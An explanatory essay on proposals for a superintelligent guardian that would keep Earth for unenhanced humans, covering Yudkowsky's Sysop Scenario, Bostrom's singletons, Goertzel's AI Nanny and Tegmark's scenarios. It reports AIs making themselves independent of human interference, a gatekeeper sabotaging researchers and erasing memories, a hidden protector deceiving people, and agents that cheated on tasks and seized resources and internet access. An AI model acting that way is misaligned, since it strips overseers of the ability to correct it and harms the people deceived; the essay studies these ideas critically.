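# A superintelligence as guardian of an Earth reserved for humans

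## The proposal and the terms it uses

In writing about the long-run future of artificial intelligence, a human reserve is a territory, usually the Earth but sometimes the whole Solar System, that belongs to biological humans and that other minds may not take over. Its inhabitants would be unenhanced humans, meaning people who keep a biological body and roughly present-day mental abilities even though they could change both. Everyone else would live outside, including people who had altered themselves past recognition and all digital minds, which are minds that run on computers, such as AIs and copies of human brains. Some of them would be superintelligences, minds that far exceed the best humans at nearly every cognitive task.

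Unenhanced humans could not hold such a border themselves. They would think more slowly, plan worse and build weaker machines than a superintelligence that wanted the Earth's metals or its share of sunlight. Treaties between human states rest partly on each side's power to hurt the other, and humans would have almost no power to hurt a superintelligence. One proposal is to have a superintelligence with values friendly to humans guard the border, and to make it strong enough that nobody outside can overrule it. This report calls that AI the enforcer, whatever its design.

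The Earth holds about three millionths of the Solar System's mass, so the outsiders would give up little of that mass by leaving the planet to humans, but they would still have to be willing to do so. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on futures in which humans survive without being in charge, argues that survival depends on AIs that care about humans at least a little. It compares this to people discovering an octopus civilisation, which they would probably not let die out if saving it were safe and took trivial resources. The AIs would also have to go on caring, which means preventing their own values, and those of their remotest descendants, from drifting.

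The outsiders might also have a moral case. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) considers a world of many competing AIs with none in overall control. According to *Superintelligence 18*, part of an online reading group's summary of the book, biological humans in that world might lead poor and meagre lives. The AIs might deserve moral consideration, and if so their wellbeing might matter more than that of the relatively few humans. A reserve would then have to withstand claims from outsiders in real need, as well as from those who were only greedy.

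### Why anyone would want a reserve

Most people would want an Earth reserved for humans because they want to go on living, and to live roughly as they do now. *Sanctuary for Humans*, a short post on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk, gives a less obvious reason.

If work on AI safety succeeds, humans will get to decide what becomes of the universe. The post sorts the main options into two kinds. Either biological humans much like today's spread through space, as in *Star Trek*, or something far stranger does: digital humans, posthumans, or matter rearranged to do as much computing, or feel as much pleasure, as physics allows. The stranger future might be better. An appendix explains that a universe of digital humans could be thousands or millions of times better than a universe of biological ones if a life in a simulated world is worth as much as a life in the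 physical world and uses fewer resources, and if the number of people matters to how good the universe is.

People alive today are badly placed to judge that argument. One of the options may have no room for them, which gives them a strong incentive to settle on whatever values keep them alive. The post adds that some of the people who shape the future might be eager to do without humans for no good reason, which would make everyone else recoil from the whole line of thought. It proposes a commitment to give all currently living humans a home indefinitely, by reserving the Earth or the Solar System for humans only. People could then think more clearly about the rest, because their own survival would be settled.

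The post supposes that the reachable universe could contain a septillion star systems (a one followed by 24 zeros). Losing all the value of one system would then be worthwhile if clearer thinking improved the rest by more than about one part in a septillion.

That calculation counts only the territory. A promise reassures people only if they believe it, and this one would have to bind civilisations that do not exist yet, for ever, and hold against minds that could easily break it. The post proposes no way to enforce it. The reserve therefore requires one star system plus whatever power it takes to guard it, and a power able to do that might well shape the other systems too. The commitment is made to humans now alive, but the reservation is permanent, so it is not entirely clear who would hold the promise once that generation has died or moved out.

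A guaranteed home would not remove every bias either. Someone with no fear of death may still want a galaxy full of people like themselves, out of attachment. The post claims only that self-preservation would have less influence, which seems right.

One reader who replied to *Sanctuary for Humans* distinguished humanity's survival from its continued control over the future, and counted control as the greater success. An AI that was minimally kind to humans but otherwise badly aligned would ensure their survival while keeping control of the future for itself. The hope expressed in the post is for both, with humans safe on Earth so that they can decide about everything else, but a reserve on its own secures only survival.

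The other point is that if everyone gets a share of the universe to run as they like, 0.1% of people can do in their share what 95% strongly want nobody to do anywhere. The reply gives the example of torturing copies of a controversial politician. An enforcer that only protected borders would also protect the torturer's share from outside interference.

### Singletons

An enforcer able to keep every other mind off the Earth would come close to what Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, called a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. In Bostrom's definition, the agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and territorial allocation. Reserving a planet for one kind of mind is a form of territorial allocation.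 For the reserve to last, the agency would also have to keep its supremacy, because it could not enforce the allocation after losing power.

Under this definition, a world government on Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies or alien civilisations within reach. This is awkward for the idea of a guardian whose authority is limited to Earth. It would be supreme only over the people it protected, and would be one power among several when facing the actual danger from outside. To be a singleton, it would also need final authority over the outsiders, including everyone who had left Earth.

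Bostrom's examples of singletons go beyond machines. They include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a human mind copied onto a computer and enhanced until it dominates the world. A set of values would also count if all sufficiently advanced cultures came to accept it, as would a moral code whose followers favoured one another so reliably that holdouts found it in their interest to join. Under this broad reading, a society of AIs that kept its own values from drifting, as *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* requires, might qualify without any one AI in command.

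Bostrom thinks people might barely notice a singleton that was a superintelligent machine. It could act as a "subtle enforcer of certain background conditions", guaranteeing security and perhaps performing a few other minimal tasks of government, while people pursued their own different goals. He thinks it is a mistake to assume that every singleton must share the failings of a large human bureaucracy, such as rigidity and a tendency to expand its own powers. Much of the appeal of an AI guardian rests on this picture, in which a farmer on the reserve could live to a great age without once dealing with the guardian. But people would also find it hard to check a power they could not detect, and they could infer little from its restraint about what it could do if it changed its mind.

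The argument for a singleton is that it can solve coordination problems that many independent powers may be unable to solve. Bostrom lists arms races, which are costly even when they do not end in war, and a race to colonise space that would use up the resources there, which a model by the economist Robin Hanson predicts if no singleton forms. He adds the danger that one state or group gains a decisive technological lead and uses it against the rest, and the danger that undirected evolution leads a population to a terrible outcome. Border security for a reserve looks like a similar problem. Even if a thousand outside powers agreed to leave the Earth alone, the agreement would fail if one of them defected and the others did not bother to respond.

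Bostrom's main worry, however, is that a singleton could be bad. When a state goes bad, its neighbours may overtake or invade it, its people may emigrate, foreign technology may filter in, and the sight of happier societies nearby may inspire reform or revolution. None of this would happen with a bad singleton, because it has no neighbours, and the whole civilisation would go bad with it. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might reduce this risk by deliberately maintaining a variety of societies within itself. That helps prevent decay in a singleton that started well, but it doesn't help if the singleton was bad from the start.

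A permanent reserve needs the same durability that makes a bad singleton so frightening. Bostrom thinks a singleton might be stable forever if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it head off internal challenges. An enforcer that lasted that long would preserve its makers' mistakes along with their promises. The risk may be unavoidable, however. Bostrom thinks life originating on Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually, and he notes that trying to prevent one, like trying to impose one by force, can require sacrifices and create risks.

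### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

The word singleton describes a position in the world. Bostrom's 2014 book uses separate terms for how an AI relates to the people it works for, and *Superintelligence 15*, from the same reading group, summarises them. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. A sovereign acts autonomously in the world to pursue objectives that may be long-range. A tool differs from these mainly in not pursuing goals of its own, although the categories overlap and some oracles would be tools.

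The term "sovereign" covers even modest systems, such as an AI that did an office job without supervision, which would not be a singleton. A singleton also doesn't require a sovereign AI, since a human world government that relied on an obedient genie would be one.

The enforcer of a reserve would almost have to be a sovereign. An oracle could warn of an attack and a genie could repel it on command, but both depend on people who think at human speed. *Superintelligence 15* argues that oversight can be prohibitively slow. Checking in once a day might cause little delay, but requiring humans to fully understand every decision could slow the system drastically, and closely supervised AIs might then lose out to more autonomous ones. A border guard that lost out in this way would lose control of the border.

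A genie could describe what it was about to do and wait for approval, but this would give people limited protection. It could not describe every consequence in a conversation, so it would have to choose which details to mention. If it is wrong about human values and does not know how it is wrong, it has no way to pick out the detail that would have made everyone say no.

Obedience is also dangerous, since an oracle or a genie serves whoever controls it. In the reading group's discussion, the writer Clay Farris Naff cited Henry VIII, Stalin and Kim Jong-un to illustrate what might happen if an aggressive narcissist controlled one. He took this as a reason to give the machine some autonomy, such as the ability to refuse a genocidal command. Bostrom also writes in his book that it isn't obvious how the four kinds rank in safety. Each kind could more or less emulate the others (an oracle can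 supply blueprints for a weapon that a genie would have built), so they differ in who makes the decisions and how often.

### Alignment and corrigibility

Alignment means making an AI's goals and conduct match what its makers, or people in general, want of it. This is difficult because of how developers build AIs. The physicist Anthony Aguirre explains in *Keep the Future Human* (2023) that an AI learns how to achieve a goal without anyone telling it how, which makes it powerful and inherently unpredictable. A reserve needs a fairly high degree of alignment, because an AI might care enough about humans to leave them alone but not enough to fight other AIs on their behalf. It also matters whose wishes the AI matches, because an enforcer faithful only to its makers would stop guarding the Earth once they no longer wanted it guarded.

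An AI is corrigible if it lets authorised humans correct it, change it or switch it off. Its makers can then try again if they got its goals wrong. Keep The Future Human calls for "strictly controllable" systems, which must also keep people deeply and centrally involved in what the system is doing, whereas a corrigible AI might act alone for years provided it stopped when told. With either kind of enforcer, anyone who could bribe, deceive or replace the person able to switch it off could disarm it, and the outsiders would be good at deceiving people. If nobody could correct the enforcer or switch it off, any error in its values would remain.

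Writers on guardianship divide into roughly four camps. The first includes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's Sysop Scenario of 2001, in which one friendly superintelligence is in charge of all matter in human space. The second accepts a guardian but wants its mandate to be narrow or temporary. The third would rely on many powers that hold one another in check, and the fourth would let no AI have a guardian's power. The camps disagree about whether a reserve needs a single enforcer, what that enforcer would have to value, how anyone could keep it from ruling the people it protects, and whether the guarantee depends on solving alignment first.

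## The Sysop Scenario

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) makes the fullest case for having one friendly superintelligence underlie everything. It is a near-book-length work from the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Most of it concerns the architecture of what Yudkowsky called a Friendly AI, one that benefits people and does not harm them. The Sysop Scenario takes up only a few pages, in which he asks what a Friendly AI would do once it had become far more powerful than everyone else.

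Yudkowsky thought it most likely that a single "seed" AI, designed to improve itself, would become superintelligent very quickly and then master nanotechnology, the building of machines at the scale of molecules. It would then have, at least potentially, nearly absolute physical power over the world, whether or not anybody wanted that. If this is right, it makes little sense to insist that no AI should have so much power, because the first such AI will have it anyway, and people can influence only what it does next. It might not use the power at all. Yudkowsky distinguished having absolute physical power from exercising absolute social power as a dictator does, and called only the dictatorship definitely unfriendly.

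In his scenario, a Sysop is a superintelligence that acts as the operating system for all the matter in human space. An ordinary operating system blocks one program from writing over another's memory, and the Sysop would protect physical things in the same way. Everyone would have a living space where they could do as they liked, and invading it without the owner's consent would be as impossible as breaking the conservation of momentum. The book's glossary describes the Sysop as "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself", and adds that it would do whatever the inhabitants asked within the rules, up to making them superintelligent too. In Bostrom's terms, it would be both a singleton and a sovereign.

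### An aggressor among many

Yudkowsky came to the scenario through a complaint about Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* (1998). In the novel, most of humanity has moved onto computers and lives in "polises", communities perhaps a few metres across that hold trillions of minds or more. A few biological people remain on Earth, only some of them with unmodified genes. Egan never explains why all these groups live peacefully. Freedom, immortality and wealth for everyone would not be enough to ensure peace, because a single aggressor can start a war.

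He then tried to imagine how such a world could grow out of the present one. In his scenario, each AI that reaches superintelligence founds a polis with its own definition of friendliness, and everyone picks the one they like. The first five are good, the sixth is an "evil solipsist" that keeps to itself, the next three are good, the tenth is another solipsist, and the next four are good. The fifteenth is an aggressor that swallows everybody in the Solar System whom an existing superintelligence is not already shielding, and there are no newcomers after that. He compares the process to turning over cards until the ace of spades comes up.

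Suppose that each new superintelligence has a chance p of being an aggressor, independently of the others. The chance of no aggressor among n of them is then (1 − p)^n. With p at 1%, that is about 37% for 100 superintelligences and about 0.7% for 500, and it drops below one half at the 69th. Making every AI ten times safer mostly delays the decline. With p at 0.1%, the chance of no aggressor among 500 is 61%, but it falls to 0.7% by about the 5,000th.

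The calculation assumes that the chances are independent, which they probably would not be. AIs built from a few shared designs would tend to be all safe or all dangerous. In the extreme case, where they all turn out the same way, there is still a 99% chance that none of the 500 is an aggressor, and a 1% chance that all of them are.

It also assumes that p never changes. A deck of cards is certain to contain an ace of spades, but p might fall as builders learned from experience and existing superintelligences began inspecting newcomers. If p started at 1% and halved after every hundred arrivals, the chance of never meeting an aggressor would level off at about 13%. If it halved after every ten, the figure would be about 82%. So a world of many superintelligences could be fairly safe if p fell quickly. But p might also rise as the technology became cheap enough for people with worse motives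 or less skill. And a group of superintelligences that could inspect every newcomer and stop the dangerous ones would already be doing much of a Sysop's job.

The last assumption is that offence beats defence, so that one aggressor is enough to ruin everything. Yudkowsky observed that offence had gained a large advantage in the twentieth century, since no shield survives a direct hit from a nuclear weapon, but he thought either side could have the advantage once technology reaches its limits. Elsewhere in the book he lists the idea that one unfriendly AI among millions could severely damage humanity as a "conservative" assumption, in the sense that an engineer is conservative when designing a bridge for ten times the expected traffic. It is sensible to prepare for such a case without predicting that it will happen.

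His own story requires less than this, because the fifteenth AI takes only people who have no defences. An Earth full of unenhanced humans without an AI of their own would be about the easiest target in the Solar System, so the argument strongly supports giving the Earth some superintelligent defender. It supports a single power over everyone only if attackers can also overwhelm people who do have defenders.

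With a Sysop, only the first superintelligence matters. If it has a 1% chance of being bad, the risk stays at 1%. In a world of many superintelligences, each with the same chance, the risk that at least one is bad grows to 63% by the hundredth and to more than 99% by the five-hundredth. The Sysop's advantage is very large, but only if it stays good. By the same formula, a guardian with a 1% chance of going wrong each century has about a 0.7% chance of staying good for 500 centuries. Yudkowsky knew that friendliness would have to survive drastic changes in the AI's intelligence and outlook, and much of his book is about designing an AI that would want to preserve it. The case for one guardian requires that design to work almost perfectly, since there would be no second guardian to notice if it failed.

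### The hell polis

If defence wins, every polis can surround itself with a wall that nobody can break. But the same wall would stop outsiders from intervening if the rulers of a polis created and tortured trillions of minds. Yudkowsky called such a place a "hell polis" and thought this moral problem even worse than war.

Together, the two arguments for a Sysop are harder to reject than either would be alone. Anyone who says that superintelligences could defend themselves against an aggressor has to accept that torturers could defend themselves too. Hell polises might also be more common than aggressors, since abusing captives you have created does not require defeating anybody. The list of fifteen AIs includes two solipsists and one aggressor, though the list is invented.

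The two arguments will not persuade the same people, however. Someone who wants a human reserve only for safety has no stake in what happens inside a sealed polis a billion kilometres away. The hell polis argument will persuade only people who think that digital minds can suffer, that their suffering matters, and that preventing it is worth putting everybody under one power. Someone might accept the first two claims and still reject the third. Outsiders may also have some influence over a sealed polis, because even though they could not force their way in, they might be able to bargain if the rulers wanted anything from them.

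A guardian that only protected borders would be no help here, as with the tortured copies of a politician in the reply to *Sanctuary for Humans*, but a Sysop would not stop at borders. Yudkowsky allowed that communities might run under their own rules on top of the Sysop, as "Sysop skins", but if anyone wrote rules that let them create and abuse another mind, the system underneath would step in. (He doubted that the future would look like this, because it didn't seem strange enough.)

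### How the rules would work

Yudkowsky argued that a power can be unlimited without being meddlesome. Most of the time, a person who disliked interference need not notice the Sysop. They could do anything they wanted with the matter they controlled, but if they tried to turn it into a laser aimed at someone else's house, they would get an "illegal operation" error and the laser would not work. He apologised for this example, which he thought sounded like a child's fantasy.

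Police mostly arrive after a crime and deter the next one by punishing somebody. The Sysop's refusal would prevent the act itself, so it would not need courts or prisons for violence. But it would have to know what people were building before they finished, and be able to tell a weapon from a telescope.

The Sysop would also have to decide what counts as consent. In *Diaspora*, a citizen who goes mad might spend tens of thousands of years in pain, because nobody in the polis may intervene without permission and the citizen's mind is too damaged to give it. Yudkowsky reprinted the passage with questions in the margins, asking how the polis defines consent and whether the citizen had seen the madness coming or authorised help in advance. He regarded all this as fine detail and expected most moral questions to come down to what the individual wanted. But a guardian would have a lot of such detail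 to settle. A rule against altering people without permission leaves open when a new mind becomes a person, and whether permission given a thousand years ago still holds. The Sysop would settle these cases for everybody, and there would be nobody else to appeal to.

In rough outline, the first superintelligence would develop nanotechnology by the fastest available route, then build a Sysop or turn itself into one. The Sysop would sweep the Earth with microscopic machines, and everyone alive would get a choice. They could upload (have their minds copied onto a computer) and receive a six-billionth share of the Solar System, based on the 2001 population of about six billion. Or they could stay on Earth, permanently or just while they thought about it. Money would make no difference, because a superintelligence with nanotechnology would have no use for it.

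Equal shares are hard to maintain if digital people can copy themselves. One person who doubled their number 33 times would have more than eight billion copies, and if the Sysop divided the Solar System again after each birth, the copies would soon own most of it and everyone would be poor. Yudkowsky proposed dividing the mass once, among the people alive at the start, and tracking property after that. Anyone who created a new citizen would have to give them a "Minimum Living Space", an amount of matter, energy and computing power. He suggested this might be enough for the newcomer to think at full speed and form new memories until the end of the universe, or until the mining probes came back from Alpha Centauri. People who copied themselves would use up only their own share, and would have to stop when it ran out. He wasn't committed to the details, and thought new resources might arrive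 so fast that nobody would need the rule.

The Minimum Living Space rule appears in a footnote, but it is important for a human reserve because it affects whether outsiders in real need have a claim on the Earth. Under the rule, nobody would come into existence in need. Even a trillion new minds would have no claim on the Earth, because their parents would already have provided for them. The Sysop would therefore protect the Earth partly by controlling births everywhere else, which a guardian that watched only the Earth's border could not do.

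### Old Earth and its pedestrians

Yudkowsky called the people who might stay behind "pedestrians", a word he took from someone who asked to be known as Debbie the Roboteer. A pedestrian keeps to human limits and twentieth-century technology when other choices are available. In the analogy, pedestrians are slow and get rained on, but they have rights, and drivers may not run them over. He gave their home the slightly mocking name of the Old Earth Refuge for the Willfully Human.

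The refuge would exist only if people wanted it, as a by-product of the Sysop's rule that nobody may change you without your consent. That rule protects a pedestrian very well against outsiders, but it does little to preserve a community of pedestrians. Anyone on Earth who wanted to upload could presumably ask the Sysop and have it done the same day. If everybody eventually asked, the refuge would be empty, and the Sysop would have no reason to think that anything had gone wrong. People who want a human way of life to continue, and not just to be free to live it themselves, would need more than this rule.

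The Sysop would also stay on Earth. Yudkowsky hoped that its presence would be "utterly unobtrusive", but it would make sure that nobody launched a hell polis, tried to assimilate the other refugees, or even used a home computer to create an AI that could be tormented. To prevent the last of these, it would need to know what every computer on the planet was running. The pedestrians would therefore be watched more closely than any population in history, though they might never notice.

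Yudkowsky argued that the Earth is a tiny fraction of the Solar System's mass, and that if at least that fraction of humanity stayed behind, it would seem fair to let them have the whole planet. The Earth has three millionths of the total mass, and the same fraction of six billion people is about 18,000. It is hard to believe that fewer people than that would turn down uploading, so by this measure the outsiders would have nothing to complain about.

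But the Sun makes up about 99.9% of the Solar System's mass. One person's equal share would weigh around a third as much as the dwarf planet Ceres, and nearly all of it would be hydrogen and helium inside the Sun. If the settlers cannot mine the Sun, or would rather keep it shining, the Earth should be compared with everything else, and it is roughly one part in 450 of that. About 13 million people would then have to stay for the Earth to be their fair share. If the settlers want rock and metal close to the Sun, the number rises to three billion, because the Earth has about half the mass of the four inner planets. If they want energy, it falls to about three people, because the Earth catches less than half a billionth of the Sun's light.

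So his remark is right for sunlight and total mass, probably still right if the Sun is left out, and doubtful for nearby rock. These calculations treat the Earth as a quantity of material, but the people who leave might also care about it because they grew up there too.

The bargain could also be unfair in the other direction. If a billion people stayed, they would be a sixth of humanity with three millionths of the mass, or about one part in 55,000 of an equal share. They might not mind, because they would have chosen the Earth and would have little use for a piece of Jupiter, but their grandchildren would not have made that choice. Yudkowsky offers the shares to everyone alive at the time and does not say what a person born on Earth a century later would get if they wanted to leave. He also does not say whether pedestrian parents would owe each baby a Minimum Living Space, which they might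 not be able to provide.

### A prediction about what the AI would choose

Yudkowsky insisted that the Sysop Scenario was not a plan. His theory distinguished between supergoals, which an AI pursues for their own sake, and subgoals, which it pursues only because it expects them to lead to something else. If you want a wet sponge, putting a dry sponge in water is a subgoal, and you would drop it if you learned that the tap was broken. Friendliness was the supergoal, and the Sysop was a subgoal that the AI would pursue only if it concluded that a Sysop would make things better for people. The programmers would not make that decision and did not need to have an opinion on it.

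Yudkowsky had taken this position before the book came out. In *Re: Goals*, a mailing list message from September 2000, he told a critic that the Sysop Scenario was a logical consequence of the AI's goals and would not have to go into its instructions (Yudkowsky, 2000). He also wrote that if humans got in the way of an AI that was trying to be friendly to them, it would remove the interference but not the humans, so it would of course invent nanotechnology and make itself independent of human interference. Such an AI is not corrigible, and its makers would have one chance to get its goals right.

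Because the Sysop was a subgoal, evidence could count against it. Yudkowsky said he would lose his reason for expecting one if someone showed that there would be no aggressor and no hell polis, or that a Sysop would not help. He also listed claims that would lead a Friendly AI to prefer many independent civilisations, among them that no single entity can be trusted with power and that it is unsafe to put all your eggs in one basket. He called the claims on this list factual. The one about eggs in one basket is, but another, that it would be morally unacceptable to impose any one underlying rule on everybody, is not obviously factual. An AI could know every fact about the consequences and still have to take a side on it.

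Leaving the question open has some merit, because a superintelligence would know far more than anyone in 2001 about whether offence beats defence, and it would be foolish to build in the wrong answer. But *Sanctuary for Humans* asks for a promise, and Yudkowsky could offer only his expectation that a good enough AI would probably let people keep the Earth if enough of them wanted it. Describing the scenario as a prediction also does less than he hoped to answer people who objected to the power itself, since anyone who switches on a machine expecting it to take charge of all the matter in the Solar System has decided who will be in charge.

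### From the Sysop to a ban

Yudkowsky abandoned the scenario before the end of 2001. On 5 December Robert Bradbury, a contributor to the Extropians mailing list, where many early transhumanists argued about the future, complained that under a Sysop people could develop only if an overlord was willing to grant them favours. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: The Politics of Dancing*, replied the next day that this pictured the Sysop as a tribal chief, who hands out favours to get something back or for the pleasure of meddling. He argued that a Sysop would no more do that than a law of physics would decide to interfere with a falling rock. But he could not explain this to a substantial minority of people, and he was tired of trying. "Consider the Sysop Scenario junked", he wrote, and advised everyone to leave the far side of the Singularity, the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, blank.

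Six minutes later he forwarded the list an earlier message, also headed *Re: The Politics of Dancing*, in which he had called the Sysop "a *prediction*, not a *decision*". He said its only use was to show that the problem of war between superhuman minds had at least one solution people could understand. He also discussed Gordon Worley's rival Unix Scenario, in which the rules are part of the underlying system and no conscious mind enforces them. He thought it would frighten people less but was less plausible, and he asked what difference it made, except to human psychology, whether a mind or a physical law stopped you from hurting someone. At least one difference is that a mind, unlike a physical law, would have to judge whether a person had consented and could get it wrong.

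In December he gave up trying to persuade people. But he did not withdraw the arguments about the aggressor or the hell polis, and nobody had refuted them, so his change of mind is not much evidence against a single enforcer.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky revised his account of what a Friendly AI should aim at. He then gradually lost confidence that anyone could build one. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, which he wrote in 2022, argues that an AI safe enough to run the galaxies without human correction is far out of reach on the first try, because what it would need to learn about human values is too strange and complicated to teach. He thought a corrigible AI was slightly less hopeless, but still lethally so. The essay doesn't favor having many superintelligences either. In 2001 he had worried that one member of such a group would turn out bad. By 2022 he expected that even if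 20 superintelligences with different goals balanced one another, they would cooperate among themselves and leave humanity out.

He now wants nobody to build superintelligence under present conditions. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote as an introduction to the risk, predicts human extinction if researchers build it with anything like the field's current understanding or methods. His book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), includes a similar condition, "using anything remotely like current techniques", as quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A page on the book's website, *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, calls for an international ban with monitoring and strict enforcement. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), a report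 by a transhumanist who disagrees with him, he proposed a treaty in a January 2026 debate with other veterans of the Extropians list. Under it, the United States and China would be ready to bomb data centres in countries that refused to comply.

He has not softened his position since. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) describe a summer when groups of AI agents at OpenAI coordinated to cheat on tasks and to gain resources and internet access. These agents were not superintelligences with different goals, so they are weak evidence for what 20 such superintelligences would do, but they do show that AIs can work together against the wishes of the people running them.

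*The Sysop and the Cassandra* summarizes a blog post by someone who recalls hearing an early talk on the Sysop. It accuses Yudkowsky of absolutism twice over, first for wanting one machine to control everything and now for wanting no machine at all. The second half of the charge is inaccurate, because he objects to building superintelligence with current techniques, not to its ever existing. But he does still think that one bad superintelligence is enough to ruin everything, and that everyone who might build one must therefore be under a single rule. In 2001 he expected a machine to enforce that rule, and hoped to look back on its creation as a victory won "cleanly, easily, and with plenty of safety margin". He now thinks that the first superintelligence built with present methods will almost certainly be a bad one, and he wants governments to enforce the rule instead.

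## Guardians with a narrow or temporary mandate

A Sysop would be in charge of everything permanently. Some writers who accept the need for a machine guardian would give it a smaller role or a temporary one. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) proposed a temporary guardian. He agreed that Yudkowsky's Friendly AI would satisfy almost everybody, but he thought nobody had any idea how to build it. He wanted a less ambitious machine first, to keep the planet under control while people worked out what kind of superintelligence they would be glad to have.

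### The AI Nanny

Goertzel argued from five premises. The first is that halting the advance of technology is not feasible. The second and third are that, as technology advances, people can do more damage with less money and skill, and humanity becomes less able to monitor what everyone is building and step in. The fourth is that an AI nanny is much easier to build than an AI that would reliably produce a good Singularity. The fifth is that holding technology back permanently, or for a very long time, would be undesirable. He called the fifth a value judgement and the other four likely but uncertain. To illustrate the danger, he imagined a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young people with scientific training teaming up with terrorists.

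He described the nanny's intelligence as only somewhat above the human level, but he had in mind roughly the gap between humans and apes. When someone asked how it would spot an invention cleverer than itself, he compared it to a friendly, intelligent person supervising a room full of chimps. The nanny would have access to online and physical surveillance systems worldwide. It would also control an enormous number of robots, robot factories, self-driving cars, and the automation systems in homes and other buildings.

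The nanny would choose whatever actions it calculated would best achieve an explicit set of goals. To keep it from turning into something else, it would have strong inhibitions against changing its programmed goals and against rapidly changing its own general intelligence. It would help to abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of useful things such as food, water, housing and computers. It would also prevent the development of any technology that threatened its ability to achieve its other goals.

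The nanny would also have a strong inhibition against any action whose result a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it in advance. It would have to keep an open mind when thoughtful people suggested that it had misread its instructions, and it would have to hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

This mandate is temporary but broad, since it includes ending poverty and death. A machine with such broad goals could treat almost any powerful technology as a threat to them. The rule about majorities would restrain it somewhat, but people who want to stay unenhanced might well be a minority, and the rule would not protect them from something that most people favoured or did not mind.

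Goertzel admitted that 200 years was arbitrary. If people solved the hard problems after 20 years, they would have to wait another 180, and he recommended patience. If they had solved nothing by the end, they could restart the nanny for a couple of hundred years, perhaps with a better condition for giving up power. His 2012 journal paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a nanny that holds off the Singularity forever. That would conflict with his fifth premise but would suit a human reserve better, because a nanny that kept to an end date would stop guarding the reserve just as a stronger mind arrived. He hoped that people who preferred to remain "legacy humans" could do so after that, but he did not claim to know.

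Still, 200 years of safety would help even someone who wanted a permanent reserve, because people could use the time to design a permanent enforcer. And because the nanny would be working to abolish involuntary death, many of the people who switched it on might still be alive when its mandate ended, with a personal interest in what came next.

The limit on the nanny's intelligence creates a more serious problem. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, had argued that AIs will tend to seek resources and power. Goertzel replied that this applies to an AI competing with rough equals, and that the nanny would have no equals unless somebody built one in secret or it met alien minds. But one reader pointed out that other teams would be building their own AIs in the meantime, and that the nanny might not be the most powerful. A rival without the same limit could improve itself as fast as it could manage,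 while the nanny had to stay roughly as intelligent as it was.

So the nanny could not guard a border with superintelligences on the other side. It could keep humans safe only by making sure no such outsiders existed, on Earth or anywhere else within reach. The reserve would therefore cover all of human space and include people who wanted to leave it.

Goertzel thought people could build an AI nanny in a couple of decades if they really tried. He expected advanced AI to come from designs with clearly written goals, like the ones he worked on, and conceded that a nanny might be harder to make from a system its designers only weakly understood. He was thinking of close copies of the human brain, but designers also have a weak understanding of the trained neural networks that now lead the field. LessWrong's *Nanny AI* reports that Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon object more generally that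 building a safe nanny would require solving most of the problems of Friendly AI anyway.

Goertzel thought installing the nanny would also take either unusual cooperation between the most powerful governments or one party acting without everyone else's permission. He disliked the whole idea and called it odious in the way that government is odious. He answered only "Oops" when asked what would happen if someone noticed a fatal flaw just after the nanny started work, too late for anyone to undo the mistake.

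### Four of Tegmark's futures

The physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017) describes twelve possible futures with far more advanced AI. Conn (2017) summarises them in *AI Aftermath Scenarios* for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark co-founded. Four of these futures would protect people on Earth in some way, with very different amounts of interference.

The gatekeeper, a superintelligence whose goal is to prevent the creation of another one while interfering as little as necessary, has the narrowest mandate. Because it is superintelligent, it does not have the nanny's problem with faster rivals. It allows helper robots of slightly less than human intelligence, which are everywhere, and lets some people merge with machines, but technological progress is permanently held back. A gatekeeper would protect humans from a hostile superintelligence but not from one another,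 since it would have no reason to stop a nuclear war or an engineered plague unless that threatened its own work. It would not reserve the Earth for unenhanced humans either, since cyborgs could buy or conquer the planet without creating another superintelligence.

A narrow goal can also allow drastic methods. Tegmark's gatekeeper might start by spreading ideas in praise of human self-determination. If researchers kept working towards superintelligence, it could discourage them, then distract them, then sabotage their work, perhaps by using nanotechnology to erase their memories of their progress. This presumably counts as minimal interference because it would hardly disturb the rest of the world, but it is a terrible thing to do to the researchers.

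The protector god has the much broader aim of maximising human happiness. It intervenes only in ways that leave people feeling in control of their own destiny, and it hides so well that many of them doubt it exists. Humanity would probably be safe from extinction, but individuals would be less safe, because the AI would have to allow some preventable deaths when a rescue would reveal its existence. People could also keep their feeling of control while the AI decided everything that mattered.

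Secrecy makes this a poor way to guarantee a reserve. *Sanctuary for Humans* calls for a promise that would stop people worrying about their own survival. A hidden protector cannot reassure anyone, because even people who had lived through a thousand peaceful years could not tell whether they had been protected or had just been lucky.

In the benevolent dictator scenario, everybody knows that an AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people think this is a good thing. The AI in the book divides the world into sectors for people with different tastes, including a religious sector, one for art, and a traditional one where people farm without fear of famine or disease. Some rules apply everywhere, such as the bans on hurting others, making weapons and trying to build a rival superintelligence. Each sector adds its own rules, and people can move between sectors. Otherwise, the AI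 lets people live as they like within their sector's rules.

A human reserve could be one of these sectors. It would be about as secure as anything in the four scenarios, because the power guarding its border would also govern everyone outside it. But the residents would depend entirely on the dictator continuing to think that the sector made people happy. If most of them moved somewhere more exciting, the dictator might reasonably give the land to somebody else.

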